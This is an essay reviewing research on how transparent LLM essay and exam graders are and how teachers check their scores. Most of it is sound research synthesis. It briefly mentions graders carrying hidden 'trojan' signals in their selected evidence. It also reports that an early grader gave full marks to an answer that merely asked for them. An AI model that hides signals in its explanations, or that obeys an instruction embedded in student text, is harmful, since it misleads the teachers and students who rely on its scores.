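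Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, objected that this guarantee doesn't cover how the words were selected. In one of their invented reviews, the reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it was so short. The selector could classify the review based on the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", which looks like a sensible reason. They called this a dominant selector.

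The selection can also carry a hidden signal. For example, a selector could take words from the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones, and the classifier could use their position and ignore their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a trojan explanation. To test for such signals, they trained another program to guess a model's decision on film reviews from the positions of the selected words alone. It was right 54% of the time for FRESH and 69% for an earlier model whose two parts were trained together, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore contained some information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

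Their alternative reverses the order, so that a model decides from the whole text, then selects words that support the decision, and then verifies them. A grader that worked this way could present its quotes as support for a score it had already chosen, so a teacher wouldn't mistake them for the steps that led to the score.

Concept bottleneck models have a similar weakness. They predict values for named concepts and compute the result from those values alone, as REC-CBM and EssayCBM do for grades. The values can carry information beyond those concepts, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a grader estimates the probability that a conclusion is valid. It might learn to give 0.9 to valid conclusions in fluent essays and 0.7 to equally valid ones in clumsy essays. The final step could then reward fluency through a value labeled as validity.

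Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would remove that signal, but a language model's record can leak information in other ways. AutoSCORE's extractor sometimes paraphrases the student, so it could write that a student "clearly and correctly" identifies the best plastic, and that praise could affect the score. Exact quotes and yes/no flags leave less room for this, but an extractor could still set the flags to fit its overall impression of the answer.

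A researcher has to edit the student's answer and rerun the extractor to detect evidence chosen to fit a verdict. Deleting the toy-car pupil's remark about repeating each run should reduce the validity count to 0 and leave the other fields unchanged. Correcting the pupil's spelling should change nothing in the record.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, using yes/no criteria from HealthBench. Another model wrote one reply meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The researchers then kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of replies by Gemma and 32.2% by Llama.

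Some of these failures may have come from the model that wrote the replies and the reversed criteria, since the researchers describe only a qualitative check of its work. A current model would probably do better. Still, if a grader's yes/no decisions barely respond to the criterion, adding them up by a fixed rule won't make the total a good explanation, because the total will barely depend on the rubric's requirements.

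Recording evidence before the verdict may reduce the influence of irrelevant information. Tapwal and colleagues had five small open-weight models compare two summaries, which in most tests were paraphrases with the same content. The models judged each pair first with false labels for the kind of system that had written each summary, then with the true labels. When the models gave a verdict directly, they changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. When they first had to write notes with quotes for each criterion and score only from those notes, they changed it in 5% to 22% of cases. Asking them to consider the same criteria without fixed notes made little difference; they changed their verdict in 76% to 82% of cases.

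Part of the improvement may come from ties. With no labels, the models called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie when they wrote notes first, and almost none when they gave a verdict directly. A tie is a reasonable verdict on two paraphrases, but a grader that has to give a score can't call a tie. The experiment also doesn't show that the verdicts came from the notes, because the researchers didn't change the notes to see whether the verdicts changed.

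### Rubric control inside 25 models

Another way to find out what determines a score is to look inside the model. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, did this with 25 open-weight base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models, which had up to 10.3 billion parameters, scored 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of English for college students. The rubric has six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, but each of the test's three tasks uses only some of them.

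The researchers first tested whether a simple formula could predict the human score from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt. On the longest task, the formula explained an average of 77% of the variation in human scores when it used each model's best layer, and it did better than chance for all 25 models. On the shortest task, it explained 43% and did clearly better than chance for only 9 models.

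They then looked for a pattern of activations for each criterion. Llama 3.3 70B produced 104 weakened versions of 26 strong responses, each made worse on one criterion. Two trained raters separately identified the intended criterion in every version. The average difference in activations between the original and weakened responses gave a direction for each criterion. The directions for different criteria were partly distinct in the two longer tasks but not in the shortest.

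A criterion can have a distinct direction without the model using that direction to score it. To test whether the model does use it, Huang and colleagues added a direction to the model's activations while it graded a weakened response, a method known as steering. If the model treats the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a response with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does.

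Steering with the matching direction raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, on scales that ran to 5 or 6. The direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. But a direction for the wrong criterion raised the score by almost as much, with the matching direction ahead by 0.007 points, or about 2% of the effect. This advantage was no larger as a share of the effect for the seven models that agreed best with human raters. Even among the most reliably measured directions, the matching one raised scores by 0.670 points and the others by 0.605.

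Huang and colleagues conclude that these models have one shared control over the score instead of a separate one for each criterion. The evidence is not conclusive, because they measured only the overall score. If a model simply added up separate judgements of grammar and vocabulary, a push towards better vocabulary would raise the total by the same amount whether the grammar was good or bad. In one check that does favour a shared control, they removed the component that all the directions had in common, and what remained no longer raised the score.

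The study shows that a model can distinguish criteria internally without those distinctions separately controlling its score. It doesn't show that the models ignored the rubric, since every model received the same grading prompt throughout. The shared control of the score could be a fault in the models or reflect the halo effect in human ratings. The researchers couldn't tell which because the responses had no human scores for each criterion.

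These base models were also weak graders, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their scores and the human ones. Larger models that follow instructions may behave differently. Researchers could use the same weakened responses to test a two-stage grader directly. If an extractor reads an essay before and after someone damages its grammar, the grammar entry should change and the argument entry should not.

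### Explaining scores from measurable features

A school could also leave the grader as it is and look for measurable features of the writing that predict its scores. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this with models based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model that outputs a score without any explanation. They trained six models on essays by pupils in grades 6 and 8, one for each combination of three essay questions and two traits, Expression (development, organization and style) and Conventions (grammar and mechanics). The models' QWK with human scores ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89.

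Hemenway and Wolfe measured 61 features of each essay, such as sentence length, vocabulary and the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences. They tried to predict the model's score from those features, because an explanation that can't reproduce the scores probably misses much of what influences them. The most readable explanation grouped the features into six familiar areas, including syntax and cohesion, and accounted for 33% to 57% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, accounted for 81% to 95% on essays not used to train it. A teacher couldn't follow its 100 trees, so the researchers used SHAP to estimate which features mattered most.

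Cohesion strength was the most important feature for all six models. It combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so it may partly measure length. Between 75% and 90% of the 20 most important features for Expression were also among the top 20 for Conventions.

Hemenway and Wolfe then compared the top 15 features with the rubric. Features that matched the rubric made up 90% to 95% of the total importance for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The low figure for Conventions could result from the program's crude measures of grammar, which checked only certain patterns of subject-verb agreement, for example, or from having one researcher decide which features matched the rubric. It therefore doesn't establish that the grammar scores depend mostly on something other than grammar.

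This method can reveal a pattern across thousands of essays that no single evidence record would show. But it finds associations and doesn't show that changing a feature would change the score. A pupil who asks why an essay got a 3 would also learn little from a list of statistical features.

The method could still help test a two-stage grader. A researcher could predict the scores from the evidence records alone and then add features such as essay length. If length improves the predictions, the scores probably reflect something that the recorded entries leave out. That could come from the answer if the scorer is given both the record and the answer, but if it is given only the record, the result would suggest that the record's wording leaks the missing information.

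### What would justify calling a two-stage grader transparent

A developer who calls a grader transparent should be able to show how often each link between the answer and the score holds. The developer should test this with the same model, prompts and kind of rubric that the school will use.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The quotes are real | A program finds the words in the student's answer |
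| The quotes support the entries | People who know the rubric, but not the score, agree with the entries after reading the quotes in context |
| The entries depend on the relevant parts of the answer | Removing a piece of evidence changes its own entry; changes to spelling or style leave unrelated entries alone |
| The score depends on the entries | Flipping or correcting an entry changes the score by the amount the rubric requires |
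| Nothing else has much influence | Length and fluency don't help to predict the score once the entries are known |

A record-only scorer with a fixed rule needs no experiment to show that its score depends on the entries, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The developer must still test whether the extractor fills in each entry for the right reason. A record-plus-answer scorer needs all of this evidence, including results for corrected entries, because those are the edits teachers will make.

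The developer should also report how often the scorer overrides the recorded evidence. If the scorer has to correct the record and give a reason each time, the teacher can see why the score changed. A further test could then check whether the score follows from the corrected record.

Wang and colleagues measured how often AutoSCORE's entries matched those of human annotators, but they didn't test whether the system's scores depend on its entries. A teacher can use the records to check whether a score is reasonable but, without the flipping test, can't assume that the records show how the model reached that score.

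## Whether evidence helps the people who check grades

Teachers who check a machine's grades have to catch the wrong scores without overturning the right ones. Quotes beside a score might help them do that, but they might also make a wrong score look well supported. To find out, researchers would need to measure how many wrong scores teachers catch, how many right ones they change by mistake, how long they spend on each answer, and how easily they can respond to a student's appeal.

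No published study appears to compare reviewers who see a two-stage evidence record with reviewers who see an explanation from a single call. In the closest experiments, people saw a model's verdict along with highlighted words, written reasons or source passages.

### Tutors who checked a model's verdicts

The closest of these to grading is *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each person judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In four of them, they also saw a verdict from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which was right about 16 of the 20 responses. One of these four showed only the verdict. The other three added highlights on the words that GPT-4 identified as meeting the standard for good praise, its written reasons, or both.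 The table gives the results for the trained tutors.

| What the tutors saw | Right when GPT-4 was wrong | Wrong when GPT-4 was right | Overall accuracy | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48% | 25% | 69.6% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | 34% | 21% | 70.3% | 5.9 |
| Verdict and highlights | 35% | 20% | 70.7% | 11.1 |
| Verdict and reasons | 25% | 16% | 72.6% | 10.3 |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 28% | 16% | 72.9% | 11.9 |

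Across both groups of participants, written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept GPT-4's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Highlights had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. Neither type of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, but both slowed people down.

With only the verdict, the tutors caught an average of 1.4 of GPT-4's four errors and overturned 3.3 of its 16 correct verdicts. They would have been 80% accurate if they had accepted every verdict. Written reasons helped only by leading tutors to overturn fewer correct verdicts, and that benefit depends on how accurate the model is. At the rates in the table, reasons would make tutors less accurate overall if GPT-4 were right less than about 64% of the time.

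The participants judged short responses in a few seconds each, and the first five verdicts they saw were always correct, which may have built their trust. A teacher reviewing an essay has much more to read and has to choose a score on a scale.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Experiments on fact-checking suggest that evidence misleads people less than conclusions do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people rated the accuracy of model-written sentences. Search results and selected snippets of evidence didn't lead people to rely on the AI too much, but verdicts and confidence scores did. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations, also found over-reliance.

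Showing people passages can also make them rely on a model too little. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked a model's answers against a source document. Those who also got the model's explanation accepted more answers and trusted the AI more than people who had only the full document. Those who got the most relevant passages accepted fewer answers than the document-only group and tended to rely on the AI too little.

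*HoT* (2025) describes a method that highlights the facts a model uses in its reasoning. People checked highlighted answers nearly 25% faster than unhighlighted ones. They recognized 84.5% of the correct answers as correct, up from 78.8% without highlights, but did worse on the wrong answers because the highlights made them more inclined to believe what they read.

A school could apply these findings by showing teachers the quotes first and the model's score only after they have chosen their own. This is easy with either a two-stage grader or a single call that returns the evidence and the score in separate fields.

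### Teaching assistants who reviewed evidence in a real course

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested FeedbackWriter, a system that works much like a two-stage grader. For each rubric item, GPT-4o finds the relevant sentences in an essay, judges whether the essay meets the item, and drafts a comment. The person grading sees the highlighted sentences beside the verdict and can change either. In a 2025 economics course at the University of Michigan, 11 teaching assistants used the system on 703 essays. They graded another 663 with the same rubrics and a similar screen, but without GPT-4o's suggestions.

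The assistants changed 11.3% of GPT-4o's verdicts according to Lu and colleagues' totals, although their counts per essay give about 8%. The assistants moved a highlight only 11 times. In interviews, they said that the highlights helped them find the right passage, and that they saw no point in correcting one once they had decided on a verdict. So a developer can't assume that evidence is correct just because reviewers left it unchanged.

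Some wrong verdicts probably got past the assistants. An expert independently judged 2,100 rubric items in 60 essays, and GPT-4o agreed with 84.6% of those judgements. If the other 15.4% were GPT-4o's errors and the reviewed essays had a similar error rate, the assistants changed too few verdicts to have corrected them all. Differences in how the expert and the assistants read the rubric could also explain part of the shortfall.

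The assistants changed about 4.6 verdicts per essay on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer rubric. But the two groups of assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so different people reviewed the verdicts the second time, and they may have been less inclined to overrule the system.

Grading took about as long with FeedbackWriter as without it, even though the assistants described the suggestions as time-saving. Similarly, in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), most participants called highlights helpful, including those whose performance suggested that the highlights hadn't helped them. Teachers' reported satisfaction with a tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

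Students' drafts improved by an average of 23 percentage points after comments written with FeedbackWriter and 17 points after ordinary comments, although GPT-4o scored the drafts. The two groups' scores on a later test of the material didn't differ significantly. The study compared providing all of the suggestions with providing none, so it can't show how much the highlighted evidence contributed.

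### How much time review takes

The best evidence of time savings comes from *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 graded each answer five times, and the human grader saw the student's work, all five scores and the model's reasoning. Six experienced graders marked sets of 30 answers with and without this help, in different orders. They were 23.3% faster with it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%.

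The typical gap between a grader's score and GPT-5.1's was smaller when the grader could see the model's score, but the average gap hardly changed. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see this as a sign of anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards the first number they see. High agreement between GPT-5.1 and graders who had seen its scores is therefore poor evidence that the scores were right. In about 3% of cases, the model and a grader were further apart than two human graders ever were.

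Some larger savings rest on weaker evidence. *Edhivo* (2026) describes a grading platform that saves more than eight hours on a class of 200, but that figure assumes five minutes per student for manual grading and two and a half for review. *A RAG Enhanced Human in the Loop Framework* reports that grading 56 lab reports took 84 minutes instead of 392. Those totals equal exactly 1.5 and 7 minutes per report, so they may be estimates rather than measured times.

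Explanations also take time to read. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026) showed seven teaching assistants a prototype that explains its score on every criterion. Four of them worried about the workload because the explanations, though short, added up to a lot of text. One said of the scores for language and referencing style, "You can almost blindly accept it." The teaching assistants who preferred to use AI for such criteria still preferred to after learning that its scores agreed with human scores less well for language than for content.

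Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared six model configurations with human graders on 28 discrete mathematics exams, but they didn't measure what reviewers corrected or how long it took. The best configurations gave exactly the human score on an average of 22% of answers per question, so a reviewer who insisted on the human score would have had to change nearly four out of five. Every model was further from the human scores with a stricter prompt that emphasized explicit evidence and complete justification than with a prompt that gave partial credit more freely.

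### Sending only the doubtful answers to a teacher

Review would take less time if teachers saw only the scores most likely to be wrong. In *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) built a grader that estimates the probability of each possible mark and sends an answer to the teacher if the mark it chooses has a probability below 0.5. Of 180 answers from a data mining exam, it would have sent 29 to the teacher, including 9 of the 12 it misgraded by two marks or more. A random 29 would include about two of those 12. An earlier version, *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote and colleagues, 2026), could automatically score 35% to 65% of the answers in three datasets with a QWK of at least 0.80.

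These figures don't show what a teacher would have done with the 29 answers they would have received, because Raikote and colleagues reran an exam that had already been marked and no one reviewed those answers. The grader had learned from 796 of the exam's 976 marked answers, so the teacher would have had only 151 fewer answers to mark. Three large errors would still have got through. An early version of the grader also gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that only asked for full marks.

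The doubtful answers are also where a persuasive explanation could do the most harm. CHiLLER's mark matched the teacher's on only 34.5% of these 29 answers, far below the 64% at which written reasons would stop helping Chen and colleagues' tutors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that it is safer to show people a model's two most likely answers instead of one. On 122 questions that the model was unsure about, people's accuracy rose with this display by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong.

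### What a reviewer can't see in the record

Reviewers can check what is in an evidence record much more easily than they can notice what is missing. If the extractor invents a quote for the toy-car answer, such as "use a heavier car", a teacher or a program can search the answer and find that the pupil never wrote it. But if the extractor misses the remark about repeating each run, every quote in the record is genuine and the score of 2 follows from the record, so a teacher who reads only the record has no reason to object.

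This is a realistic worry, since AutoSCORE's count of design improvements was wrong in 28.3% of the answers that Wang and colleagues checked. None of the experiments above deliberately left evidence out of a record to see whether reviewers would notice. Chen and colleagues' experiment offers a hint, because three of GPT-4's four errors in each condition rejected effective praise, and in those cases its highlights probably missed some of the words that made the praise effective. Tutors caught about as many errors with the highlights as without them.

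Even with the full answer in view, a teacher may be more likely to miss a sentence that the extractor missed if other parts are highlighted. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) cites research from 1974 in which students remembered highlighted passages better than the rest of a document, and a later study in which irrelevant highlights impaired comprehension. In *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019), people who rated answers tended to base their decisions more on suggested words when those words were marked.

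Sapkota and Murshed propose a reviewer checklist with the same gap. Reviewers check whether the model's reasons cite the student's actual work, but not whether the model overlooked any of it. They also check whether similar answers got similar scores, which could expose an omission if the extractor found the same point in another student's answer.

### Ways to catch omissions

The most direct remedy is for the teacher to read the whole answer before seeing any marks on it. Lu and colleagues' assistants said they made their own judgements before looking at GPT-4o's, and one of Keulemans and colleagues' participants wanted the same order, with "the teacher first". This protects against omissions and anchoring, but it loses much of the time that automated grading is supposed to save.

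A simpler option is to list every criterion, including those for which the extractor found nothing. Empty entries show the teacher what to look for. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) similarly recommends using AI to point out which parts of a report have insufficient or unclear evidence. FeedbackWriter also lists every item, and several assistants preferred it to err on the strict side. They would check an item it wrongly reported as missing, but if it wrongly reported one as met, one assistant said, "I might skip over something."

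Teachers can't find partial omissions by looking for empty entries. If a pupil suggests two design improvements and the record lists only one, the entry looks complete. A program could help by showing the teacher every sentence that the record doesn't cite. The teacher could read these quickly for a 50-word science answer, but not for an essay.

Schools can also have people regrade a random sample in full without seeing the record or the score. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues had teaching assistants do this for some answers. If omissions affect 5% of scores, a sample of 60 answers has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected score (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The sample should include answers that the grader was confident about, because a teacher who reviews only the doubtful ones will miss any omissions in the rest. Sampling shows how common omissions are, but it doesn't correct the scores outside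 the sample.

For high-stakes exams, a person can mark every answer. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), which tested models on Estonian exams, proposes replacing one of the two human raters with a model and having a moderator settle large disagreements. This would reduce human marking by at most half. If the remaining rater doesn't see the model's evidence, omissions in that evidence can't influence the rater's score.

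Students may be the best people to spot an omission, because they know what they wrote and can compare it with the record. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), teachers reported that students questioned the AI's evaluations and expected teachers to confirm, revise or clarify the results. No study here measured how long an appeal takes with or without a record, but one of Lu and colleagues' assistants said that comments attached to specific passages made it easier to reconstruct why a score was given when a student asked for a regrade. Appeals mostly correct errors that lower a student's score, since few students will complain that the extractor gave them credit for something they didn't write.
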